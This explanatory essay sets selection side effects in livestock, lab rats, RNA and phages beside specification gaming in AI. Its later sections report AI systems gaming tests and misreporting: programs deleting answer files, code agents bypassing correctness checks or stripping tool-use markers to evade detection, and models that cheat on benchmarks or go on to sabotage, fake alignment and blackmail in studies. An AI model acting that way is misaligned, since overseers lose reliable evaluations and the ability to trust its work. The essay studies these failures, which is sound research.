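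Oxygen supply may explain the heart trouble. Poultry keepers once saw ascites mainly at high altitude, where the air is thin, but since about 1980 it has also appeared at sea level. Fast growth needs more oxygen, and selection for growth has made the heart and lungs smaller relative to the body.

Selecting chickens for weight also changed their appetite. In one long experiment, researchers bred one line for high weight at eight weeks and another for low weight. When they damaged the part of the brain that signals fullness, the light birds became obese and the heavy birds did not, which suggests that the signal no longer worked in the heavy line. On the first day of life, researchers could force-feed light-line chicks 150 percent more than they ate by choice, but could not get heavy-line chicks to take any more than they chose to eat. The heavy birds seem to eat until the gut is full. Selecting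 for weight favours such birds because eating more is one way to grow faster.

The side effects also depend on the exact criterion. Severe leg defects affected 28 percent of males in a line selected for weight at six weeks, but only 3 percent in a line selected for growing on less feed. Mortality was 7.4 percent in the first line and 2.0 percent in the second. Selecting for feed efficiency instead of weight still carries risks, however, because heart failure and ascites were also common in fast-growing birds that needed little feed.

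Farmers can often manage a side effect without removing its cause. Male turkeys grew so heavy that they injured the hens in mating, so breeders switched entirely to artificial insemination and went on selecting for weight. Broiler farmers routinely limit the adult weight of their breeding birds, which otherwise become less fertile. In slides titled *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection*, the geneticists Misztal and Lourenco describe a general pattern in which better management makes up for losses in traits that conflict with the selected ones. Such management keeps farms productive but lets the genetic damage build up unnoticed.

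### Selecting on several traits at once

Rauw and colleagues recommend a broader breeding goal, even at the price of slower gains in production. The standard tool for this is the selection index, which H. Fairfield Smith devised for plants in 1936 and Lanoy Hazel adapted to livestock in 1943. The breeder states the goal as a sum,

H = v₁g₁ + v₂g₂ + …

where each g is an animal's breeding value for a trait and each v is the worth of one unit of that trait. Breeding values are not directly visible, so the breeder ranks animals by an index of their records, x:

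I = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The weights, b, make the index match H as closely as possible. If the records are uncorrelated and measured in standard deviations, the weights for two traits are

b₁ = v₁V₁ + v₂C and b₂ = v₁C + v₂V₂

V₁ and V₂ are the genetic variances, which here equal the heritabilities, and C is the genetic covariance between the traits. In an example with milk and fertility, the variances are 0.3 and 0.03 and the genetic correlation is −0.5, so C is about −0.047. If the breeder values a unit of fertility twice as highly as a unit of milk, the weights are 0.205 for milk and 0.013 for fertility. Even with a positive weight, fertility falls 96 percent as fast as it would if the breeder ignored it. To hold fertility steady, the breeder would have to value it about five times as highly as milk, and milk yield would then rise only 39 percent as fast as it would if the breeder selected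 for milk alone.

If the breeder knew every breeding value exactly, however, an index that valued fertility twice as much as milk would improve both traits. A breeder can learn little about a cow's genes for fertility from her own record, but a great deal about a bull's from the records of his many daughters. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Daughter Pregnancy Rate (DPR)* gives the heritability of the pregnancy rate as only 2.9 percent, yet the reliability of a Holstein bull's evaluation can reach 99 percent.

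An index can therefore fail on a trait that it includes. In 1981, Kashyap and colleagues reported that flightiness rose in laying hens even though the index gave it a negative weight. As the milk example shows, this can happen even when the weights are correct. Wrong estimates of the genetic correlations could also cause it, and Muir and colleagues suspected this problem in their quail. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* gives another reason, from the geneticist Douglas Falconer. Variants that improve both traits spread first, and soon all the animals carry them. The remaining genetic differences increasingly come from variants that help one trait and harm the other, so the conflict between the traits grows as selection succeeds.

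### How far did dairy fertility recover?

Norway included fertility in its dairy index in 1972. The United States had no genetic evaluation for fertility until 2003, when VanRaden and Seykora announced that pregnancy rate would receive 7 percent of the emphasis in Net Merit, an index of lifetime profit. The new index ranked recent bulls almost exactly as the old one had, with a correlation of 0.98.

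*Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* reports that the pregnancy rate has risen since 2000 and attributes the rise to the shift toward selecting for health and reproduction. But the observed rate rose more than its genetic part, so management also contributed, including programmes that use hormones to time insemination. Genes still matter under good management. In herds that treated all cows alike, first-calf cows in the top quarter for genetic merit in pregnancy rate conceived after 165 days, compared with 195 days for those in the bottom quarter.

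It is hard to say how much of the 9-point loss Holsteins have regained. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding reports an average Holstein pregnancy rate of 32.19 percent from December 2025 data, but it revised the calculation in 2026, so older averages may not be comparable. Pregnancy rate now has only 2.1 percent of the emphasis in Net Merit, but breeders don't necessarily care less about fertility, because the national evaluations have since added other measures of it, such as conception rates. In 2023, *Genome-wide association and genomic prediction for a reproductive index* described poor fertility as a persistent problem in American Holsteins and a frequent reason for culling.

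Breeders also can't tell from the measure alone what they are improving, and the count of adult beetles had a similar problem. According to *Targeted use of automated estrus detection and strategies to improve fertility outcomes*, cows can score well because they ovulate sooner after calving, need fewer inseminations, or show clearer signs of heat, so that farmers inseminate them earlier. Clearer signs are less useful on a farm that inseminates by schedule.

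Breeders could raise fertility faster by selecting for lower milk yield, but Virginia Cooperative Extension warned in 2005 that this would probably do more harm than good. Breeders now select young animals by their DNA, which has more than doubled the rate of genetic gain in Holsteins, and new side effects may be appearing. Misztal and Lourenco list informal industry reports of short teats and more calf deaths in dairy cattle and of poorer sow survival in pigs. No controlled comparison like Minnesota's supports these reports, so they are best treated as warnings.

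### Did selection for tameness give foxes floppy ears?

The most famous correlated response, in tame foxes, is much less certain than the ones on farms. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness, starting with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. In the usual account, he selected wild foxes only for their behaviour, and within ten generations their descendants had floppy ears, curled tails and piebald coats. Many biologists took this as proof of a "domestication syndrome", a set of traits that appears in mammals as a by-product of tameness.

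Lord, Larson and colleagues challenged this account in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019). The foxes' ancestors came from fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred them since the 1880s. Photographs from Prince Edward Island show friendly foxes in 1922, and breeders there had deliberately selected for white spotting. The paper also collects the published trait frequencies for Belyaev's selected and unselected foxes.

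| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes | Known earlier in Canada? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White spotting | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

The evidence is weakest for floppy ears. The two groups barely differ, and the figures count pups whose ears still drooped after three weeks, not adults. The groups differ much more in white spotting and curled tails, but foxes raise their tails when excited, so a curled tail may be part of the friendly behaviour that Belyaev selected for.

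Selection for tameness could have made a trait more common even if some foxes already had it. Correlated responses normally act on existing variation, as in Holsteins. Lord and colleagues allow for this by asking whether a trait appeared or quickly became more common once selection began, whether it was significantly more common in selected animals, and whether tamer individuals were more likely to have it. They found no data on the last question for any of the fox traits. In rats selected for tameness, white spotting and low fear were not inherited together.

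They also suggest that chance changes in a small population could explain the differences. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* notes that the experimenters brought in foxes from other farms to limit such changes. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the experimenters selected only one line for tameness. The experimenters could also see the coats and tails of the foxes they were judging, and may have favoured some without meaning to.

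Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the experiment from the start and later ran it, disputed the criticism. Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story* reports that she conceded that under 10 percent of fur-farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive. Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepted some points about the foxes' origins but called the criteria too restrictive. They wanted to define the syndrome by the traits domestic animals share, whatever the cause. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, replied that even this looser definition has little support, because many studies compare modern breeds with animals that are not their wild ancestors.

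The dispute remains open. *The domestication of the larynx*, from 2024, still treats the foxes as strong evidence that selecting for tameness changes other traits. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* accepts that there is a syndrome but gives it a different cause. By 2025, in *Invited reply*, Spengler and Oliveira were arguing with other researchers over how to define domestication. To link the foxes' spots to tameness, someone would still have to show that spotted foxes in the selected line are tamer than their unspotted relatives.

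Both sides agree that the selected foxes are tame. Holsteins do give more milk, and broilers do grow faster. These animals have the trait that breeders selected, and any harm lies in traits that the breeders did not measure or valued too little. Breeders can look for that harm by measuring more traits. A hen that seems docile but is frozen with fear is a different problem, because the measurement does not reliably show the trait it is meant to show.

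## When has selection rewarded passing the test without the intended trait?

A rat may make few errors in a maze because it learns quickly, or because it is hungrier than other rats and less afraid of the apparatus. A breeder who sees only the error count cannot tell which. The psychologist Robert Tryon used error counts to breed two lines of rats at the University of California, Berkeley, and another psychologist later tested both lines to find out what had changed.

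### The maze rats

Edward Tolman tried a similar experiment before Tryon. According to Wahlsten's critical review (1972), Tolman bred two lines of rats for two generations, selecting on a "rough pooling" of errors, running time and perfect runs. He gave up because a rat's results in his maze were almost completely inconsistent from one test to the next.

Tryon therefore chose a more consistent measure. Each rat ran 19 trials through a maze with 17 blind alleys, and its score was the total number of times it entered a blind alley (Tryon, quoted in Hall, 1951). From 1927, Tryon mated the rats that made few errors with one another, and did the same with the rats that made many. According to *Tryon’s Rat Experiment*, an online summary of the research, the "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" lines had separated almost completely after seven generations.

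According to the summary, the experimenters' expectations are unlikely to explain Tryon's result. In 1963, Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode told students that ordinary rats were bright or dull, and the supposedly bright ones did slightly better. But Tryon's maze was automatic, so nobody handled the rats during a trial, and the gap between his lines was much larger than the one in the students' rats.

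A test can give consistent results while measuring the wrong trait. If hungry rats make fewer errors, a rat with a strong appetite will do well in trial after trial. Its score will be reliable, and may be heritable, but it won't show that the rat is good at learning.

In 1949, L. V. Searle tested rats from both lines on other tasks, including different mazes and escape from water. The bright rats did better on some tasks, but the dull rats equalled or beat them on others, and Searle found no general difference in learning ability. The bright rats worked hard for food but were less eager to escape from water, and they were timid in open spaces. The dull rats cared less about food and feared mechanical parts of the apparatus. A rat that shies away from a moving door may enter a blind alley, which counts as an error. If this happened often, automating the maze introduced a new source of bias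 while removing an old one.

Tryon (1939) instead attributed the differences to "relational-set formation", roughly the ability to grasp how the parts of the maze fit together, as opposed to learning each turn separately. He also reported that the rats still differed markedly at the nineteenth trial, by which time practice had stopped improving their scores. But a lasting difference in appetite or fear would produce the same pattern. Searle's tests are better evidence on whether the bright rats were generally cleverer, because he used tasks that Tryon had not selected on.

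These results are weaker evidence on why the bright rats made fewer errors. There was only one bright line and one dull line, and Wahlsten notes that breeders in these experiments also inbred their lines, which lets traits become fixed by chance. The dull line could therefore have become afraid of machinery by chance, without that fear causing its errors. A researcher could check by crossing the two lines and testing whether the more fearful grandchildren also made more errors.

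Tryon set out to breed good and bad maze runners and to show that the difference was hereditary, and he succeeded. The result would have disappointed only someone who hoped that the maze would select for general intelligence.

### RNA that stopped being a virus

A test can also make a trait unnecessary. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) selected the genetic material of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, only for fast copying. The virus's genes are made of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and an enzyme called a replicase copies them.

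The researchers put Qβ RNA in a tube with purified replicase and the building blocks of RNA. After 20 minutes, they moved 0.02 of the 0.25 millilitres to a fresh tube with replicase and building blocks but no RNA. They made 74 transfers, gradually shortening the copying time to five minutes. Any type of molecule that wasn't copied became about twelve times rarer at each transfer, so the molecules that copied fastest soon made up almost all of the RNA.

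After the fourth transfer, the tubes no longer produced RNA that could infect bacteria. By the ninth, no molecules of the original length remained. The final RNA had lost 83 percent of its sequence, and new copies appeared 15 times as fast. Its shorter length would explain roughly a sixfold increase, because the replicase enzyme had only 17 percent as much to copy. Mills and colleagues thought the rest came from a better fit with the replicase. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the RNA had lost all three of its genes but kept the sequence by which the replicase recognizes it.

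Some popular accounts report an even larger loss. *Viruses and Evolution* says that the RNA shrank from 4,217 units to 218 in the same number of rounds, a loss of 95 percent. A loss of 83 percent would have left about 700 units. The figure of 218 probably describes an RNA from a later experiment.

In nature, a Qβ molecule needs its genes because they carry the instructions for the virus's coat and part of the replicase. In the tube, the researchers supplied the replicase and nothing required a coat, so the genes only slowed copying down. Like the cows in the barn, the RNA was tested in a different environment from the one it would normally have to survive in. But Mills and colleagues were asking what would happen if the RNA only had to multiply quickly, and they wrote that the answer was predictable. They were not trying to breed a better virus, so, as with Wade's beetles, there was no separate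 goal to miss. They also suggested that the short RNA might be used to interfere with the real virus, because it still attached strongly to the replicase.

Researchers who want RNA that both copies well and carries a working gene have to select for both. In *Combinatorial selection for replicable RNA by Qβ replicase* (2017), Yumura, Yamamoto and colleagues worked with a system in which the RNA carries the replicase gene. They wanted to add more genes, but the replicase copies only RNA that folds tightly, and the RNA of most genes does not. They therefore selected sequences for copying while preserving the gene's function.

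### You get what you screen for

*Protein engineering*, a 2026 review, describes the Qβ experiment as a forerunner of directed evolution, the breeding of molecules for human use. In the usual cycle, researchers make many variants of a gene, put them into cells that produce the corresponding proteins, test the proteins and start again from the best. Enzyme engineers have a saying about the test, "you get what you screen for".

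The test often differs from the intended use because engineers have to measure thousands of variants quickly. Suppose they want an enzyme that breaks down a stain. If the reaction causes no visible change, they may replace the stain with a similar substance that releases a dye when the enzyme cuts it. A mutation that helps the enzyme bind the dye will raise its score, even if the enzyme cuts the stain no better. Engineers can guard against this by testing the best variants on the real stain before each new round. This test is slow, but it involves far fewer variants.

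Screens for binding have a similar weakness. *In Vitro and Ex Vivo Selection Procedures*, a review of work on DNA and RNA, dates the wide use of such methods to 1990. Researchers typically fix a target molecule to a plastic surface or beads, add a huge mixture of random variants, wash away whatever does not stick, and copy the rest for the next round. Variants that stick to the plastic instead of the target also survive the wash and get copied.

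Variants that bind the plastic can easily outnumber those that bind the target. If one variant in a million binds the target, one in ten thousand binds the plastic, and both survive the wash equally well, the plastic binders will be a hundred times as common among the survivors. More rounds will remove variants that bind neither, but will not change this ratio. Researchers therefore often expose the mixture to bare plastic first and discard whatever sticks.

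Even this precaution misses variants that succeed at the copying step but not at the binding step. Brammer and colleagues reported an example in 2008 from phage display, a method in which viruses called phages carry random peptides (short protein chains) on their surface. They screened a commercial collection of phages for peptides that bind zinc and repeatedly recovered one that did not. Other laboratories had found the same peptide while looking for molecules that bind quite different targets.

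The phage with this peptide became common because it also carried a mutation that made it multiply faster. After each wash, researchers grow the surviving phages in bacteria to get enough for the next round, which favors phages that multiply quickly. This phage became common even when Brammer and colleagues grew the collection with no target at all. A phage with the mutation but no peptide also grew faster, while one with the peptide but not the mutation grew normally. These two comparisons show that the mutation caused the faster growth and the peptide merely accompanied it. Nobody has yet separated cause from accompanying trait in this way for the spots on Belyaev's foxes.

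### Programs that passed their tests

Evolutionary algorithms apply the selection criterion automatically, so a fault in it can go unnoticed for many generations. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers for first-hand accounts of surprising results and chose 32 from about 90 submissions. In their judgement, the most common surprise is that the scoring formula favoured something other than what the researcher intended. Because the accounts were chosen for being surprising, the collection can't show how often such results occur.

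One of the stories resembles Tryon's maze experiment. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. They changed which objects were edible every generation so that networks could not inherit the answer. Each network encountered the objects several times and was rewarded or punished for eating them. Some networks scored very well although they had almost no internal connections and ignored most of what they could sense. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could choose correctly by doing the opposite of whatever had just earned a reward. The researchers solved the problem by randomizing the order.

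In another case, a program could pass the tests by returning no data. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them, and it scores each candidate by how many tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order.

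A second GenProg experiment scored candidates by how closely their output matched correct answers in a set of text files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once. The researchers read the winning programs, found that they were still broken and traced the scores to a single candidate that had deleted the answer files. When the files were missing, the scoring code gave every candidate full marks. Deleting them therefore gave that candidate no advantage over the others, so the change could ruin the experiment by occurring once, without selection favouring it. In both experiments, the researchers got working repairs after they changed the scoring or prohibited certain actions.

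Charles Ofria wanted to see how digital organisms, programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time, would adapt to frequent mutations without also becoming faster at copying. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, moved the mutant to a separate test environment and measured how fast it copied itself there. It removed any mutant that copied faster than its parent.

Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. An organism whose code happened to stop copying when it received those inputs looked slow in the test, survived, and copied quickly everywhere else. He changed the test to use random inputs, like those in the main environment, but speeds still rose. Organisms could copy faster by performing certain tasks, and some now performed them only part of the time. An organism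 that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria succeeded by abandoning the separate test and measuring copying speeds in the main environment, where he removed any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

Sniffer dogs that watch their handlers would pass a test by responding to a cue the trainer did not mean to give. Ofria's organisms passed by responding to a cue that distinguished the test from ordinary life. Both needed only to respond to particular inputs, not to understand that they were being tested.

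### When language models write the variants

Older evolutionary algorithms changed programs at random. Several recent systems instead use a language model to write the changes, then keep the programs that score best and include them in the model's prompt as examples for the next round.

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips. It scored each kernel that gave the right answer by its speed relative to the standard PyTorch software. Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that the company claimed its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. The company had already thrown out some early results in which kernels reused answers from a previous PyTorch run.

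Outsiders could not reproduce the claimed speeds. A Twitter user who tested the kernels helped Sakana find that some of them bypassed the correctness check through a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory. The company apologized, strengthened the evaluation and promised to revise its results.

KernelBench, the set of tasks that Sakana used, makes this kind of shortcut possible because it runs the reference program before the new kernel, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). A kernel that finds the reference answer still in memory can return it without doing the calculation. The paper also found that KernelBench varies the numbers in its test inputs but not the inputs' shape or arrangement in memory, so it can accept kernels that are wrong.

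Sakana has described the memory flaw as affecting only a small percentage of cases, but selecting for speed makes exploits much more common among the kernels kept than among those generated. Suppose that one kernel in a hundred skips the calculation and appears to give a 50-fold speedup, while the rest give at most a twofold speedup. If the system tries 40 kernels for each task and keeps the fastest, it will keep an exploit for about a third of the tasks.

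In the company's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. The average fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with loopholes. Some kernels had appeared to run 50 to 120 times as fast as the PyTorch versions only because they exploited loopholes. The drop in the average may slightly overstate the problem, since excluding a faulty task also removes any real improvement on it.

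Many of these kernels did not break into the evaluation code. Some tasks contain steps that have no effect on the answer, and a kernel can gain speed by leaving them out. Such a kernel is correct for the task as written, but its speed is weak evidence of how well the system can write kernels for real use. Other kernels worked only for the inputs in the test. Lange and colleagues built a new set of tasks that tests each kernel under several conditions and measures its running time in more than one way.

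Exploits remained a practical problem in 2026. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own kernels with those in Sakana's public archive on 59 tasks. For each task, the researchers reviewed the fastest archived kernel that had passed the correctness test, rejected it if it gamed the task or merely called PyTorch, and moved to the next fastest until they found an acceptable one. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study of thousands of runs with three leading models, agents improve their code against one set of tasks, and the researchers judge it on a different set that the agents cannot see.

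Even when a mathematical problem has an exact answer, the program that checks it can accept a wrong one. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, also uses language models to evolve programs. In 2025, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It matched or improved on many of the best known results, but they also described a "cheating phenomenon" in which it exploited weak checks. Some of these checks only approximated a condition. For example, a program may check that a function is never negative by testing it at a thousand points, and a candidate can score well by dipping below zero between them. A check that proves a bound for every interval between the points prevents this.

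In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved coding agents, starting with one that could edit files and run commands. Over 80 rounds, agents rewrote their own code, and the researchers scored each new version on programming problems. Versions with higher scores were more likely to become parents. The share of problems solved rose from 20 to 50 percent on the SWE-bench benchmark and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the Polyglot benchmark. Much of this gain was probably real, because the improvements carried over to other language models and other tasks.

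Language models sometimes claim to have used a tool, such as a program that runs tests, when they have not. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that did this less. Their scoring code looked for markers that the system adds to its records of tool use. One agent got a high score by removing the markers, which disabled the detection without solving the problem. The researchers could trace this because the system keeps its earlier versions and a history of changes.

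They also found that such exploits were more frequent when the agents could see the scoring code. Hiding the code would have made no difference in GenProg, which changed programs at random and could find an exploit only by chance. A language model can read the scoring code and write an exploit directly. It may also have learned to exploit tests during its own training, since *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports many recent cases in which a model's exploit looked deliberate.

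## How closely do the cases match specification gaming in machine learning?

The current definition of specification gaming comes from a group at the AI company DeepMind. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defined it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". An evolved program that returns an empty list instead of sorting fits this definition. A cow that is slow to conceive also disappoints the people who selected her ancestors, but she doesn't fit the definition because she gives the milk they wanted.

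### What counts as specification gaming?

Krakovna and colleagues took most of their examples from reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system so that it earns more of a numerical reward. In one example, researchers who wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and the arm turned the brick over instead of stacking it. In another, designers gave a boat-racing agent points for hitting green blocks along the course, and the agent drove in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. A weaker learning algorithm might never have found these solutions, so Krakovna and colleagues expect specifying the task correctly to matter more as algorithms improve.

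Whether a surprising solution counts as specification gaming depends on what the designer intended. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped brick on the same spectrum as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished expert players. They know of no objective way to separate the two, except that people wanted AlphaGo's result and didn't want the flipped brick. A researcher who only wants to know how well an algorithm maximizes a given score has no reason to mind a loophole.

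Some other failures resemble specification gaming. A system can do what people wanted but cause harmful side effects, as when a robot mops the floor and ruins the carpet. It can also perform badly in an environment unlike the one it learned in. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) treats side effects, reward gaming and changes of environment as separate problems. Each of its small test worlds has a hidden function that scores how well the agent does what the designers want, so researchers can compare that score with the reward the agent receives.

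A system may also learn a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points out that this can happen even when the specification is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training, going to the end of the level usually meant getting the coin, so the agent learned to go to the end. It did not exploit a flaw in the reward, and its mistake showed only when the coin was somewhere else.

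An agent that pursues the wrong goal differs from one that simply makes mistakes in an unfamiliar environment. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with an internal model of its environment. A better model should reduce the mistakes, but if the agent is pursuing the wrong goal, it may only help the agent achieve that goal.

Writers on AI often blur these terms. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists specification gaming and goal misgeneralization as synonyms or close relatives of "reward hacking", the more common name in work on language models. One system can have several of these failures at once. But a breeder would change the measurement to close a loophole, add a trait to the index to address a side effect, and test animals where farmers will keep them to address a failure in a new environment.

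### Reward hacking in language models

Most of the current evidence comes from programming tasks scored by automatic tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating by altering the tests in existing sets of problems to contradict the written instructions. They told the models to put the instructions first, so any program that passed had violated its instructions. With one altered test per task, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks from large software projects but only 2.9 percent of the short, self-contained problems.

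The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. In a version of the short problems where two tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under a loose prompt and 1 percent of the time when the prompt told it to stop and report faulty tests. A model therefore has no single rate of cheating, just as egg number has no single heritability.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for a cause of specification gaming. They built eight settings, most of which involve no programming. In one, a model working as a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording a sale that doesn't count. They compared four pairs of models, each pair being a model before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve its reasoning. In every pair, the later model exploited the settings more often,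 with increases from 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the programming settings and 43 percent in the others.

The increase is partly due to greater ability, because the earlier models struggled with some of the complicated settings and could not have exploited them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also could not tell whether the leading commercial models had been rewarded for similar exploits in training or had only learned a style of reasoning that leads to them.

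In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) could observe the training directly because they ran it themselves on small models. The models could either solve an arithmetic puzzle or make it trivial by tampering with the files around it. The researchers trained them on whether the tests passed and separately recorded whether the arithmetic was right. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to tamper.

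In the next experiment, the researchers began by training models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model. Fewer than 200 of these, or 1.2 percent, contained cheating. Several models that had not cheated before learned to tamper, and by the end one did so in 96 percent of its answers. The cheating examples were included because the researchers had followed the common practice of keeping every example that passed the tests. In the same way, a breeder who keeps every high-scoring animal also keeps those that score well for the wrong reasons.

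### Does reward hacking spread to other misbehaviour?

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported the results of training models in programming environments with exploitable tests. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned the exploits also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be better aligned than they were. The most reliable remedy was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. Models told this still exploited the tests, but they did not develop the other harmful behaviors.

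Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an openly available model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about how to get round the tests. They then evaluated it in simulated conversations and fictional workplace scenarios, where it could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the law. Misbehaviour rose only in the runs where the model learned to exploit the tests. When the training prompt described the exploits as acceptable, misbehaviour scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned them.

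A breeder would call this spread a correlated response, because training rewarded one behaviour and others changed with it. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute also replicated the spread, at least in part, but found no measurable benefit from such prompts as a remedy in the models they tried. Jose and Stastny used only one model and one training environment, and how a model behaves in an invented blackmail plot may be a poor guide to how it behaves in real use.

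### When cheating changes the measurement

Cheating also makes it harder to find out what a model can do. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and its estimate of the time horizon depended on how it counted the cheating attempts.

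| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR considers none of the estimates robust. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. Discarding those attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR also says its own prompts and task wording may have influenced how often the model cheated. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

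Models differ widely in how often they game specifications. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from zero for two Claude models to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that rates had fallen over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, but could not rule out that the cheating had only shifted to harder tasks.

### Three questions for each case

The breeding cases can be compared with specification gaming in machine learning by asking three questions about each case. Did the animals, molecules or programs meet the literal criterion? Did the people who set it intend a further outcome that they failed to get? Did the difference between the criterion and the intended outcome make the success possible?

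The last question is the hardest, but AI researchers have a useful test for it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) counts an answer as hacking if it earns the reward while a loophole exists but fails once the researchers remove the loophole. A breeder can similarly ask whether the winners would still have won if the criterion had included what it left out.

| Case | Criterion met? | Intended outcome missed? | Success through the gap? | Best description |
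|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial hens | Yes, in single cages | Yes, in shared cages with intact beaks | Probably not | Failure in a new environment |
| Quail chosen for their own growth in group cages | By the parents, but average weight did not rise | Yes | Probably | Close match |
| Wade's beetles | Yes | No further outcome intended | No | Successful selection |
| Muir's doctoral beetles | Yes | Only if the aim was thrifty beetles | Yes, by his account | Match for a hypothetical breeder |
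| Dairy cattle | Yes | Not for milk, but yes for fertility | Partly | Harmful side effect |
| Maze rats | Yes | Only if the aim was intelligence | Possibly | Depends on the aim |
| Qβ RNA | Yes | No further outcome intended | No | Successful selection |
| Phages that did not bind zinc | Yes | Yes | Yes | Close match |
| Evolved programs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full match |

The evolved programs fit best because AI researchers developed the idea with such programs in mind. GenProg's empty list is a plain example, but the program that deleted the answer files is slightly different. Krakovna and colleagues use the term "reward tampering" for cases where a system alters the objective itself, or the place where a computer stores it, instead of exploiting a loophole in the objective's wording.

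Among the cases involving living things, the phages most closely match specification gaming. Brammer and colleagues in effect ran the counterfactual test by growing the phages with no target to bind, and found that binding had nothing to do with the winning phage's success.

Among the animals, the quail match specification gaming most closely. A bird got full credit for growth even if it had grown by keeping others from the feeder. In his second line, Muir also counted each bird's effect on its companions, which comes close to testing what happens when the loophole is closed. Only that line gained weight. The evidence is weaker than for the phages, though, because Muir bred only one line with each method.

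The quail also differ from the racing boat in that their average weight stayed flat, while the boat's score went up. A breeder ranks birds against one another, so some always come out on top even if the whole flock gets no heavier. A quail can therefore rank higher by keeping its rivals lighter. The boat didn't need to hold back rivals to score, and it could collect points without limit.

### Why the hens are a poor match

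The commercial hens are the most famous of these cases and one of the least like specification gaming. The robot arm got its reward by flipping the brick. Pecking, however, cannot have helped the hens' ancestors get selected for breeding if breeders tested each bird alone in a cage, as Muir says the industry did.

One could object that Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment, along with the reward, as part of the task specification. On this reading, a breeder who tests hens alone for farmers who house them together has specified the task badly, and the hens have satisfied that bad specification. The case therefore seems to fit the literal definition.

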